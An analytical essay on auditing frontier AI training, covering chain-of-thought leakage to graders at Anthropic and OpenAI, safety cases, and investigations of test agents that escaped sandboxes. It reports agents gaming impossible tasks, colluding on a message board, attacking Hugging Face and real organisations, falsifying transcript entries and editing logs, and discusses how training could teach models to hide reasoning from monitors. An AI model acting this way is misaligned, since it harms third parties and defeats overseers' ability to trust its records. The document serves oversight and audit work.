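Red-teamers test safeguards that a developer has already built. Some safety rules apply while a model is still in training, and an auditor can check compliance with them only through the training records. One such rule forbids showing a model's chain of thought to the automated graders that reward it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt, as a scorer does in a test. Unlike in a test, the training software then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called an episode.

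### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes tests, and honest fixes succeed 30 per cent of the time. The model can cheat by altering the tests, and a grader that sees only the finished code misses half of these cheats, whether or not the model wrote "I'll change the tests" in its reasoning. Because cheating succeeds more often than honest fixes, training will encourage it, but without encouraging the model to hide it. Staff who read the reasoning can then discover the problem and fix the grader.

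Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and fails every attempt that admits to cheating. Honest work still succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and cheating without admitting it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Training therefore favours a model that cheats and leaves the plan out of its reasoning. Staff would see fewer admissions and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour as a promising but imperfect form of oversight. The researchers warn that it may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Developers rely on it heavily. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability here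 means how well people can identify things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

### The list of runs and the design of the rule

The auditor first needs a list of every training run and every reward function, the code that turns a grader's marks into a reward. As with test runs, the list should come from a source such as the computing cluster's records, not from the team that has to follow the rule. If engineers edited a reward function during a run, the auditor should treat it as two reward functions. The list should also include abandoned runs, since a later model may have started from a copy saved during one.

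The auditor then examines the rule's design. Anthropic may at first have had no clear rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports that graders had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. If so, an auditor could have reported the lack of a clear rule, but not a breach.

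The wording can also leave gaps. A rule that covers only graders might allow software to discard every episode in which a monitor found suspicious reasoning. The model would then learn only from the remaining episodes, which could have much the same effect as rewarding acceptable reasoning.

A developer could enforce the rule by having one shared piece of code remove the reasoning before any grader receives an episode. If each team writes its own code instead, each can make the same mistake of leaving the reasoning in. Redwood suspects that this happened at Anthropic, with many groups building training tasks in parallel and nobody responsible for checking them all, but it calls this wild speculation.

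### Scanning what the graders received

The auditor compares the reasoning from each episode with the exact text that the grader received to find out whether staff followed the rule. Software can search every stored episode for matching passages. It will miss reasoning that another program summarised before it reached the grader, and it will raise false alarms when the model repeats a sentence from its reasoning in its answer. A person therefore has to read some of the results.

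If the developer has no such software, a person can read a random sample of episodes. Redwood thinks 100 samples would probably have exposed Anthropic's largest breach, which affected about 8 per cent of episodes, provided the reader knew what to look for. If a breach affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 episodes, this is 99.98 per cent if the share is 8 per cent, 78 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, and 1 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent. At a share of 0.01 per cent, the auditor would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one.

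Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in stored episodes and scoring them again. Suppose a grader gives one episode 6 or 7 out of 10 each time it scores the original, and 3 after the change. The reasoning must be reaching the grader, even if the text search found nothing. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the reasoning isn't reaching the grader, because a grader may receive it and react only to certain remarks. The auditor should therefore include changes that a grader would be likely to mark down, such as an added admission of cheating.

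### The breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's largest disclosed breach affected Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described in April as the company's most capable model to date. Redwood's 8 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's risk update for that model. The same technical error had already gone unnoticed through the training of at least two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was but acknowledged that the error might have affected the model's opaque reasoning and its ability to keep secrets.

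Anthropic had also found a smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have changed its procedures. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours and built a fairly reliable check for faulty training tasks in a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but even ten times as much work would have been a small effort for a company of Anthropic's size. In Anthropic's defence, Redwood adds that the company's risk report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring.

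In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It pointed to how openly the models wrote about misbehaving, and it had heard that some staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI later built software to detect when reasoning had entered the reward, ran it on past training runs, and found breaches that neither the models' behaviour nor the assurances of staff had revealed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that the fault affected 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that it also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

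Redwood's reviewer was unsure how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL training was affected. The 1.5 per cent might have been a share of all the training or only of the portion in which the fault occurred. If that portion was a fifth of the total, the overall share would be 0.3 per cent. An auditor's report should state the total on which each percentage is based.

### When 1 per cent means every episode

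Even a correct percentage can mislead. In this invented example, graders saw the reasoning in 1 per cent of a model's training episodes.

| Kind of task | Episodes | Episodes in breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 600,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Mathematics | 300,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Office work | 90,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Reporting its own mistakes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

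The breach affected all 10,000 episodes about reporting mistakes. If it had been spread evenly, it would have affected only 100 of them. As a result, every reward for admitting a mistake came from a grader that could read the model's reasoning. The model may have learned to keep its mistakes out of its reasoning in the situations where staff most want to read about them. Tests of its reasoning on programming tasks could still show no problem.

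A random sample of 100 episodes would have a 37 per cent chance of missing this breach. If the auditor took 25 episodes from each kind of task, she would be certain to find it.

Anthropic's breach was concentrated too. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a statement that the error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If these tasks made up 10 per cent of all episodes, graders saw the reasoning in four out of five of those episodes. The commenter wondered whether the model's reasoning differed between these tasks and software engineering. An auditor could check this by using the unaffected tasks as a comparison group.

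A breach can also be concentrated in one part of training. Redwood thinks even the error that affected less than 0.01 per cent of episodes plausibly changed the model's behaviour, because it occurred near the end of training.

### The effect on the model

OpenAI concluded that its breach was unlikely to have done much damage. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. The model's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would have been a much more relevant test.

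Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern that the breach had raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about rare events. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes and the grader penalised it each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the average reward and the monitorability score hardly changed.

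The reviewer multiplied 1.5 per cent by 0.1 per cent and got 150 episodes in a million, but the correct answer is 15. The error somewhat weakens the reviewer's argument, which was that OpenAI's training may be so extensive that even this tiny fraction of it exceeds the amount in almost any published experiment on the subject. Only OpenAI knows how much training there was, and it treats the amount as commercially sensitive.

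OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one involved more affected episodes than any of its released models, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties, but noted that others, such as rare remarks about misaligned goals, might change at a different rate. An auditor could test this more directly by adding such remarks to several thousand stored episodes and checking whether the grader gives those episodes lower scores.

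Another possible measure is how well a model can control its reasoning when told to, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3 per cent of long chains of thought. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that can't avoid a word on request might still have learned to leave some subjects out of its reasoning.

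Perfect compliance with the rule would not guarantee honest reasoning either. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which may pass on the old models' habits. Rewards for the final answer can also change the reasoning that leads to it. Redwood thinks it very plausible that both matter more than OpenAI's small breach. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

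### Safety cases before training continues

Both companies disclosed their breaches after the affected models had finished training. OpenAI has since proposed requiring developers to assemble evidence earlier. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned RL run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation.

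Ideally this documentation would be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI wants them for models that are still in training. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

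A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence, and an auditor can test each of them. The example below is invented.

| Part | Example | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the model tries to leave its test environment during this run, staff will stop it before it reaches an outside system. | Is the claim definite enough to be wrong, and does it cover every environment in the run? |
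| Argument | The model writes down its plans, monitors recognise such plans, and staff respond within 20 minutes. | Would the claim follow if all of this were true? What if the model can escape in five minutes, or without writing a plan? |
| Evidence | A scan of what graders received, tests of the monitors, and records of past alerts. | Do the results trace back to original records, and does the auditor get the same results when she repeats the tests? |

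The scan from the audit of graders supports the claim that the model writes down its plans, but it can't establish that on its own. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers need to be able to make several such claims with confidence, including that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developer and that staff would detect any reasoning behind an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo agreed in November to assess both of these claims at OpenAI.

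Many of OpenAI's guidelines are specific enough for an auditor to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several, including the rule on graders, reviews of training data, transcript storage that nobody can alter, and monitors that can automatically pause a run. The auditor could try to edit a dummy transcript, or trigger a harmless alert and see whether the run stops. OpenAI also wants limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and the auditor would check that staff set the limit before they saw the model's result. The guidelines cover only RL training, so a case that followed them would not show that the finished model is safe to release, or even to use within OpenAI.

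After agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor could repeat the replay, but would first ask whether engineers had used the same records to improve the monitors. If they had, the test shows only that OpenAI would catch the same attack a second time. An incident in September is better evidence because it happened during real training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

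OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. It also says that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. An auditor would ask who chooses which decisions the group reviews, and would look closely at the ones it did not review.

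### Writing a case for a decision already made

Critics of safety cases object that a developer can write one to reach the conclusion it wants. By the time staff write the case, the company has spent heavily on the model and usually wants the run to continue. The company also chooses the claim, the evidence and the standard of proof. OpenAI's report on its grader breach illustrates this problem, though nothing suggests bad faith. Redwood's reviewer found the report very reasonable if readers give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume it reports evidence selectively.

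Supporters can reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to criticize. Redwood's reviewer saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and complained that it lacked crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. An executive's private judgement that the model seemed fine would have given the reviewer much less to examine. A written argument helps only if the critic sees it before the decision and can ask for more evidence.

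OpenAI's guidelines also include dissents, in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Senior leaders would then have to approve the run. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, identifies these leaders as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would ideally add the board and ordinary technical staff. As it stands, only senior managers have a veto. He also worries about the reliance on listing risks, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. That seems right, since a list doesn't protect against dangers that nobody thought to include.

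An outside auditor can reduce the bias by starting from the training records instead of the finished case. She can draw her own sample of episodes and look for test results that the case left out. Some bias would remain, because the developer still designed most of the tests.

A better way to test the objection is to check whether safety cases ever fail. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, so its managers will sometimes accept an unwelcome result. But that decision became public at about the same time as the proposal, and it concerned a release, so it is weak evidence of how safety cases for training will work. An auditor should ask for every case written since, including rejected drafts, and compare each rejected draft with the version that managers approved. The process probably worked if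 engineers repaired a grader or ran new tests in between, but the objection has some merit if only the wording or the threshold changed.

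## The records behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An auditor who traces a result back to its transcripts needs them to be complete and genuine. Whether they were came into doubt in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one run of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the attack and how far readers can trust the records of it.

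### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. This was unplanned, as it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

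Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them on 11 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

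Faulty tasks distorted scores on the coding benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed. In ExploitGym, faulty tasks also gave agents a reason to misbehave. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by an unintended route. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

The transcripts suggest that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that they did so to steal the test's solutions. The investigators could correct that account because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

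### The terms of the investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
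- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions, all of which concern the agents or the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July, which fairly describes the evidence because almost every transcript the investigators read came from those days.

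Much of the earlier evidence no longer existed. Agents were already leaving each other messages in June. On 6 July, while dealing with the security problem, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which it says erased the old messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement. For the rest, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps. A developer can avoid this loss by copying a compromised system before wiping it.

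The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the terms of the investigators' work. As some protection, the report opens with the investigators' statement that OpenAI removed nothing important that the text does not mention. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

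OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. OpenAI says in it that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The outside investigators did not see the report beforehand and had no mandate to check it. They relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

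### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators planned a single two-day visit. They began with about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up.

OpenAI had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a selection helps to reconstruct a break-in but is a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was, because an agent that read the board and declined to take part would be less likely to appear in it.

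In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They later proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader set because collecting it would have taken much longer, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to work with the data they already had. In their second draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events, because their transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the attack.

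OpenAI repeated their analysis, reached a similar result, and invited them back again on 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, for a total of about 1,300. A simple search had found every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned messages on the main board. Someone else could repeat the search and check that it returned the same runs.

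The investigators had little formal power, but they could say publicly that their records were incomplete, which seems to have helped them get more evidence.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The investigators could use the message board as an independent check on the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, then for every message on the board there should be a transcript that shows an agent writing it.

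On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of the 15 to a transcript. OpenAI searched more carefully and found 6. It then took a larger sample, which included about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, allowing for matches it had missed.

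The investigators repeated the test with the final set of transcripts, drawing another 100 messages and telling an AI agent to search exhaustively for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases, identified only the probable author in 6, and found nobody in one. The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because one message fitted two categories.

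From these results Wijk and colleagues drew two conclusions that are easy to confuse:

- The agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.
- The transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

The figures differ because a transcript can belong to the right agent and still have gaps. Some transcripts stopped while their agents were apparently still working. Others lost a stretch when the agent's software environment reset. One agent sent two of the sampled messages during a lost stretch, and in its later reasoning it mentioned seeing messages that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity.

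The conclusions follow reasonably from the two results, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points on the second. Even with a larger sample, the test could not reveal an agent that read the board but never posted, or one that communicated only through another channel. Agents did use other channels, including another part of the same software store and files on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages in the store. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it closely.

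The test also depends on the AI agent's matches being correct. The agent had instructions to try creative methods when a first search failed, which should find more authors but might also produce false matches. A person could check this by looking up 20 of the 93 matches in the transcripts.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without those timestamps, the investigators could see the order of events within one transcript, but could not easily tell which of two agents had acted first.

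They solved most of this problem by looking for moments when an agent had learned the actual time, for instance by checking the date on its computer or receiving a dated reply from a website. The agents often received these website replies only because they had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended to give them.

The investigators then estimated the times in between by assuming that all steps took equally long. Suppose a transcript shows a time of 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 160. They would date step 130 to 14:30. But if one of the other steps had taken 40 minutes, step 130 would have happened at about 14:10 or 14:50, depending on whether the long step came after or before it.

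To measure the errors, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. In about 139,000 such trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. However, known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly tested the method where other known times were close by.

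The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had already found clock readings for ten of them, and these readings were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and the estimates for them were right to within a few minutes. This check was valuable because the exact times came from outside the transcripts, but ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional errors of several hours.

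The reconstructed times are good enough to show that activity against Hugging Face rose sharply around midday on 11 July. They are less reliable for establishing which of two agents made a discovery first. In one case, an automated search dated an act of tampering to before the message board existed, and the investigators concluded that the date was probably wrong.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. An auditor would look for the answer in the records of the system that starts and stops the runs.

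### Falsified entries in the transcripts

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of what happened. Agents wanted to be able to do this because they expected the imaginary scorer to read their transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

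All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. However, their first automated search for deception missed the tampering entirely, and a later search designed to find it missed tampering by the agent that had started the message board.

Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents falsified records more extensively without anyone noticing, though they cannot rule it out. An agent would have had to progress from crude tests to a forgery that left no trace, and they would expect to have seen some attempts of middling quality in between. The absence of such attempts is reasonable evidence against widespread forgery, but weaker evidence against a handful of cases.

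OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But they could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to supply the right files.

An auditor could test the transcripts' authenticity more directly with records that neither OpenAI nor its agents controlled. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face in its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If Hugging Face's servers recorded an intrusion by an agent at a time when the agent's transcript showed a harmless command, either the transcript or the estimated time would be wrong. Matching these records to the transcripts would be laborious because agents sent some of their traffic through another company's server.

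### AI agents as readers of the evidence

The investigators had six days on site, and many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If the average were 3 million tokens, or a little over 2 million words, one person would need about 150 hours to read a single transcript and about a century of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, tampering with records, and trying to warn a human. They explained each passage they flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, but the agents produced well over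 a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches nobody had time to read much of the output.

The agents made mistakes that took a while to discover. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. The agent did not go on to alert anyone in any of them.

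Other errors were matters of judgement. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it replied that the summarising agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

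This was harder to dismiss as ordinary carelessness because the reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was therefore reviewing the conduct of its own copies. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected one. They also worried that reading about so much collusion might make the model more inclined to collude.

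An auditor of accounts would not let an employee under investigation summarise the evidence, even if the employee had shown no sign of dishonesty. The investigators needed AI to cover this much material in the time, but that does not explain why they had to use Sol. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model, but it could have run an openly downloadable model on its own machines. Even a less capable model would have been useful as a second reader of a sample.

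Wijk and colleagues suspected that Sol's account was too charitable about the agents' motives and perhaps overstated how well they worked together. Its reports of misconduct are therefore more convincing than its failure to find some kinds of misconduct. This makes the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans one of the weaker ones, although OpenAI's researchers said that their own scans, which were not yet finished, had found nothing notable either.

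The figure of 700 attackers also came from one of the automated searches. An auditor could check it by having people read the relevant parts of 50 transcripts that the model had counted as part of the attack and 50 that it had not. She could also plant passages with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the model flagged.

### Whether the terms were too narrow

Critics objected to nearly every part of the agreement. The period it covered excluded message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. Some critics added that an investigation is not independent if its subject can edit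 the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a broader proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder summarised the proposal.

| What METR's proposal called for | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers |
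| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90 per cent of the board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

METR had also allowed for a narrower investigation that could establish basic facts sooner, acknowledging that a full one could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues similarly defend their work, saying that they valued coming in while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, that its staff were forthcoming, and that the company twice invited them back to fill gaps. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. Platformer points out that OpenAI gave outsiders this access voluntarily and had no obligation to publish so much detail.

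The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The investigation covered little, as its critics say, but that does not make its answers wrong. The investigators were unusually open about how they tested their evidence on the questions they did address, and they published the weaknesses they found. Readers can learn a good deal from the report about what the agents did on one message board in one week, but not whether OpenAI should have detected the attack sooner or whether its remedies will work. The investigators gave no opinion on OpenAI's controls, which is consistent with the PCAOB's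 rule on restricted audits.

The end date is the hardest restriction to defend. It makes sense for a history of the attack on Hugging Face, but what agents did to OpenAI's systems in the following week could have affected the evidence.

### Keeping records out of the agents' reach

By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a group of machines that ran the software store, including the message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to do this before 13 July and found no case where one succeeded, but they had no transcripts from the later period. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, partly because agents had little reason to, but they could not rule it out.

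The transcripts were safer because OpenAI recorded them through a separate mechanism. Agents commonly edited the log files they could reach from inside their test environments, but these edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators read. If OpenAI had kept only those log files, an agent could have removed the evidence of its own cheating.

Separate storage did not prevent the false entries, because a secure archive stores any entry it receives, whether true or false. The agent must also have no control over the point where a system captures each action. In October 2026 METR argued that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record and display what those systems do as security-critical infrastructure.

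An auditor can test whether records are protected from tampering by assuming the worst, for example that an agent has become administrator of every machine it can reach from its task. She asks an engineer with those rights to try to change an old record, delete one, and insert a false one, using dummy data. If any attempt succeeds without raising an alarm, the control has a design fault, even if no agent has exploited it yet. The developer then has to move both the recording process and the only complete copy of the records to a place the tested system cannot alter.

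## Searching old evaluation logs for missed incidents

Well-protected records are of little use if nobody reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in some cases as early as April. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, that the July search had missed.

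### The July search

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted the search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after that disclosure. They looked for runs in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. They found signs of this on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. They identified the three cases the next day.

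In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers, and its instructions said that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left internet access available. Some models then attacked real systems as though they were part of the exercise. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and four of the six involved the same organisation.

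Nothing had alerted Anthropic at the time, and the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why. The company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain its models. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company-wide security effort that began in April had tightened many other defences but overlooked evaluations, especially those in partners' environments.

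Anthropic does not give the size of that sample. A random 1 per cent sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six affected runs, and a 10 per cent sample would have had a 47 per cent chance. The reviewing software would then still have had to identify the incident in the log.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar objected that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the cases. The timing of Anthropic's search supports this objection. The company did not wait for a complaint, but it started searching after an accident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Without that accident, the April runs might still be unread.

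### Why the fourth case came later

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. In a later assessment of the models' behaviour, Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff noticed the missed set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and in it they found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

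Even if the agents correctly judged every transcript they read, they could still have missed this one. An independent list of runs, such as Irregular's own, could have exposed the missing set. Anthropic found the gap only because an outsider was about to see the files, which suggests that arranging an outside review can help even before the review starts.

Anthropic says only that it discovered the fourth case in August. Its post of 31 August discusses the July cases but does not mention another, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. The delay between discovery and disclosure could therefore have been 9 to 39 days. There may be a good reason for it, such as giving the affected party time to respond, but an auditor would need the exact discovery date to judge.

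Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records of reinforcement learning. Software first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

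That result is reassuring, but it covers only "many" evaluations, so someone should list which ones Anthropic left out and why. The wording also leaves open that the search may have turned up lesser cases. In a separate scan of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found faulty settings that its models had exploited, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

### What Anthropic changed

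Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems are off limits.

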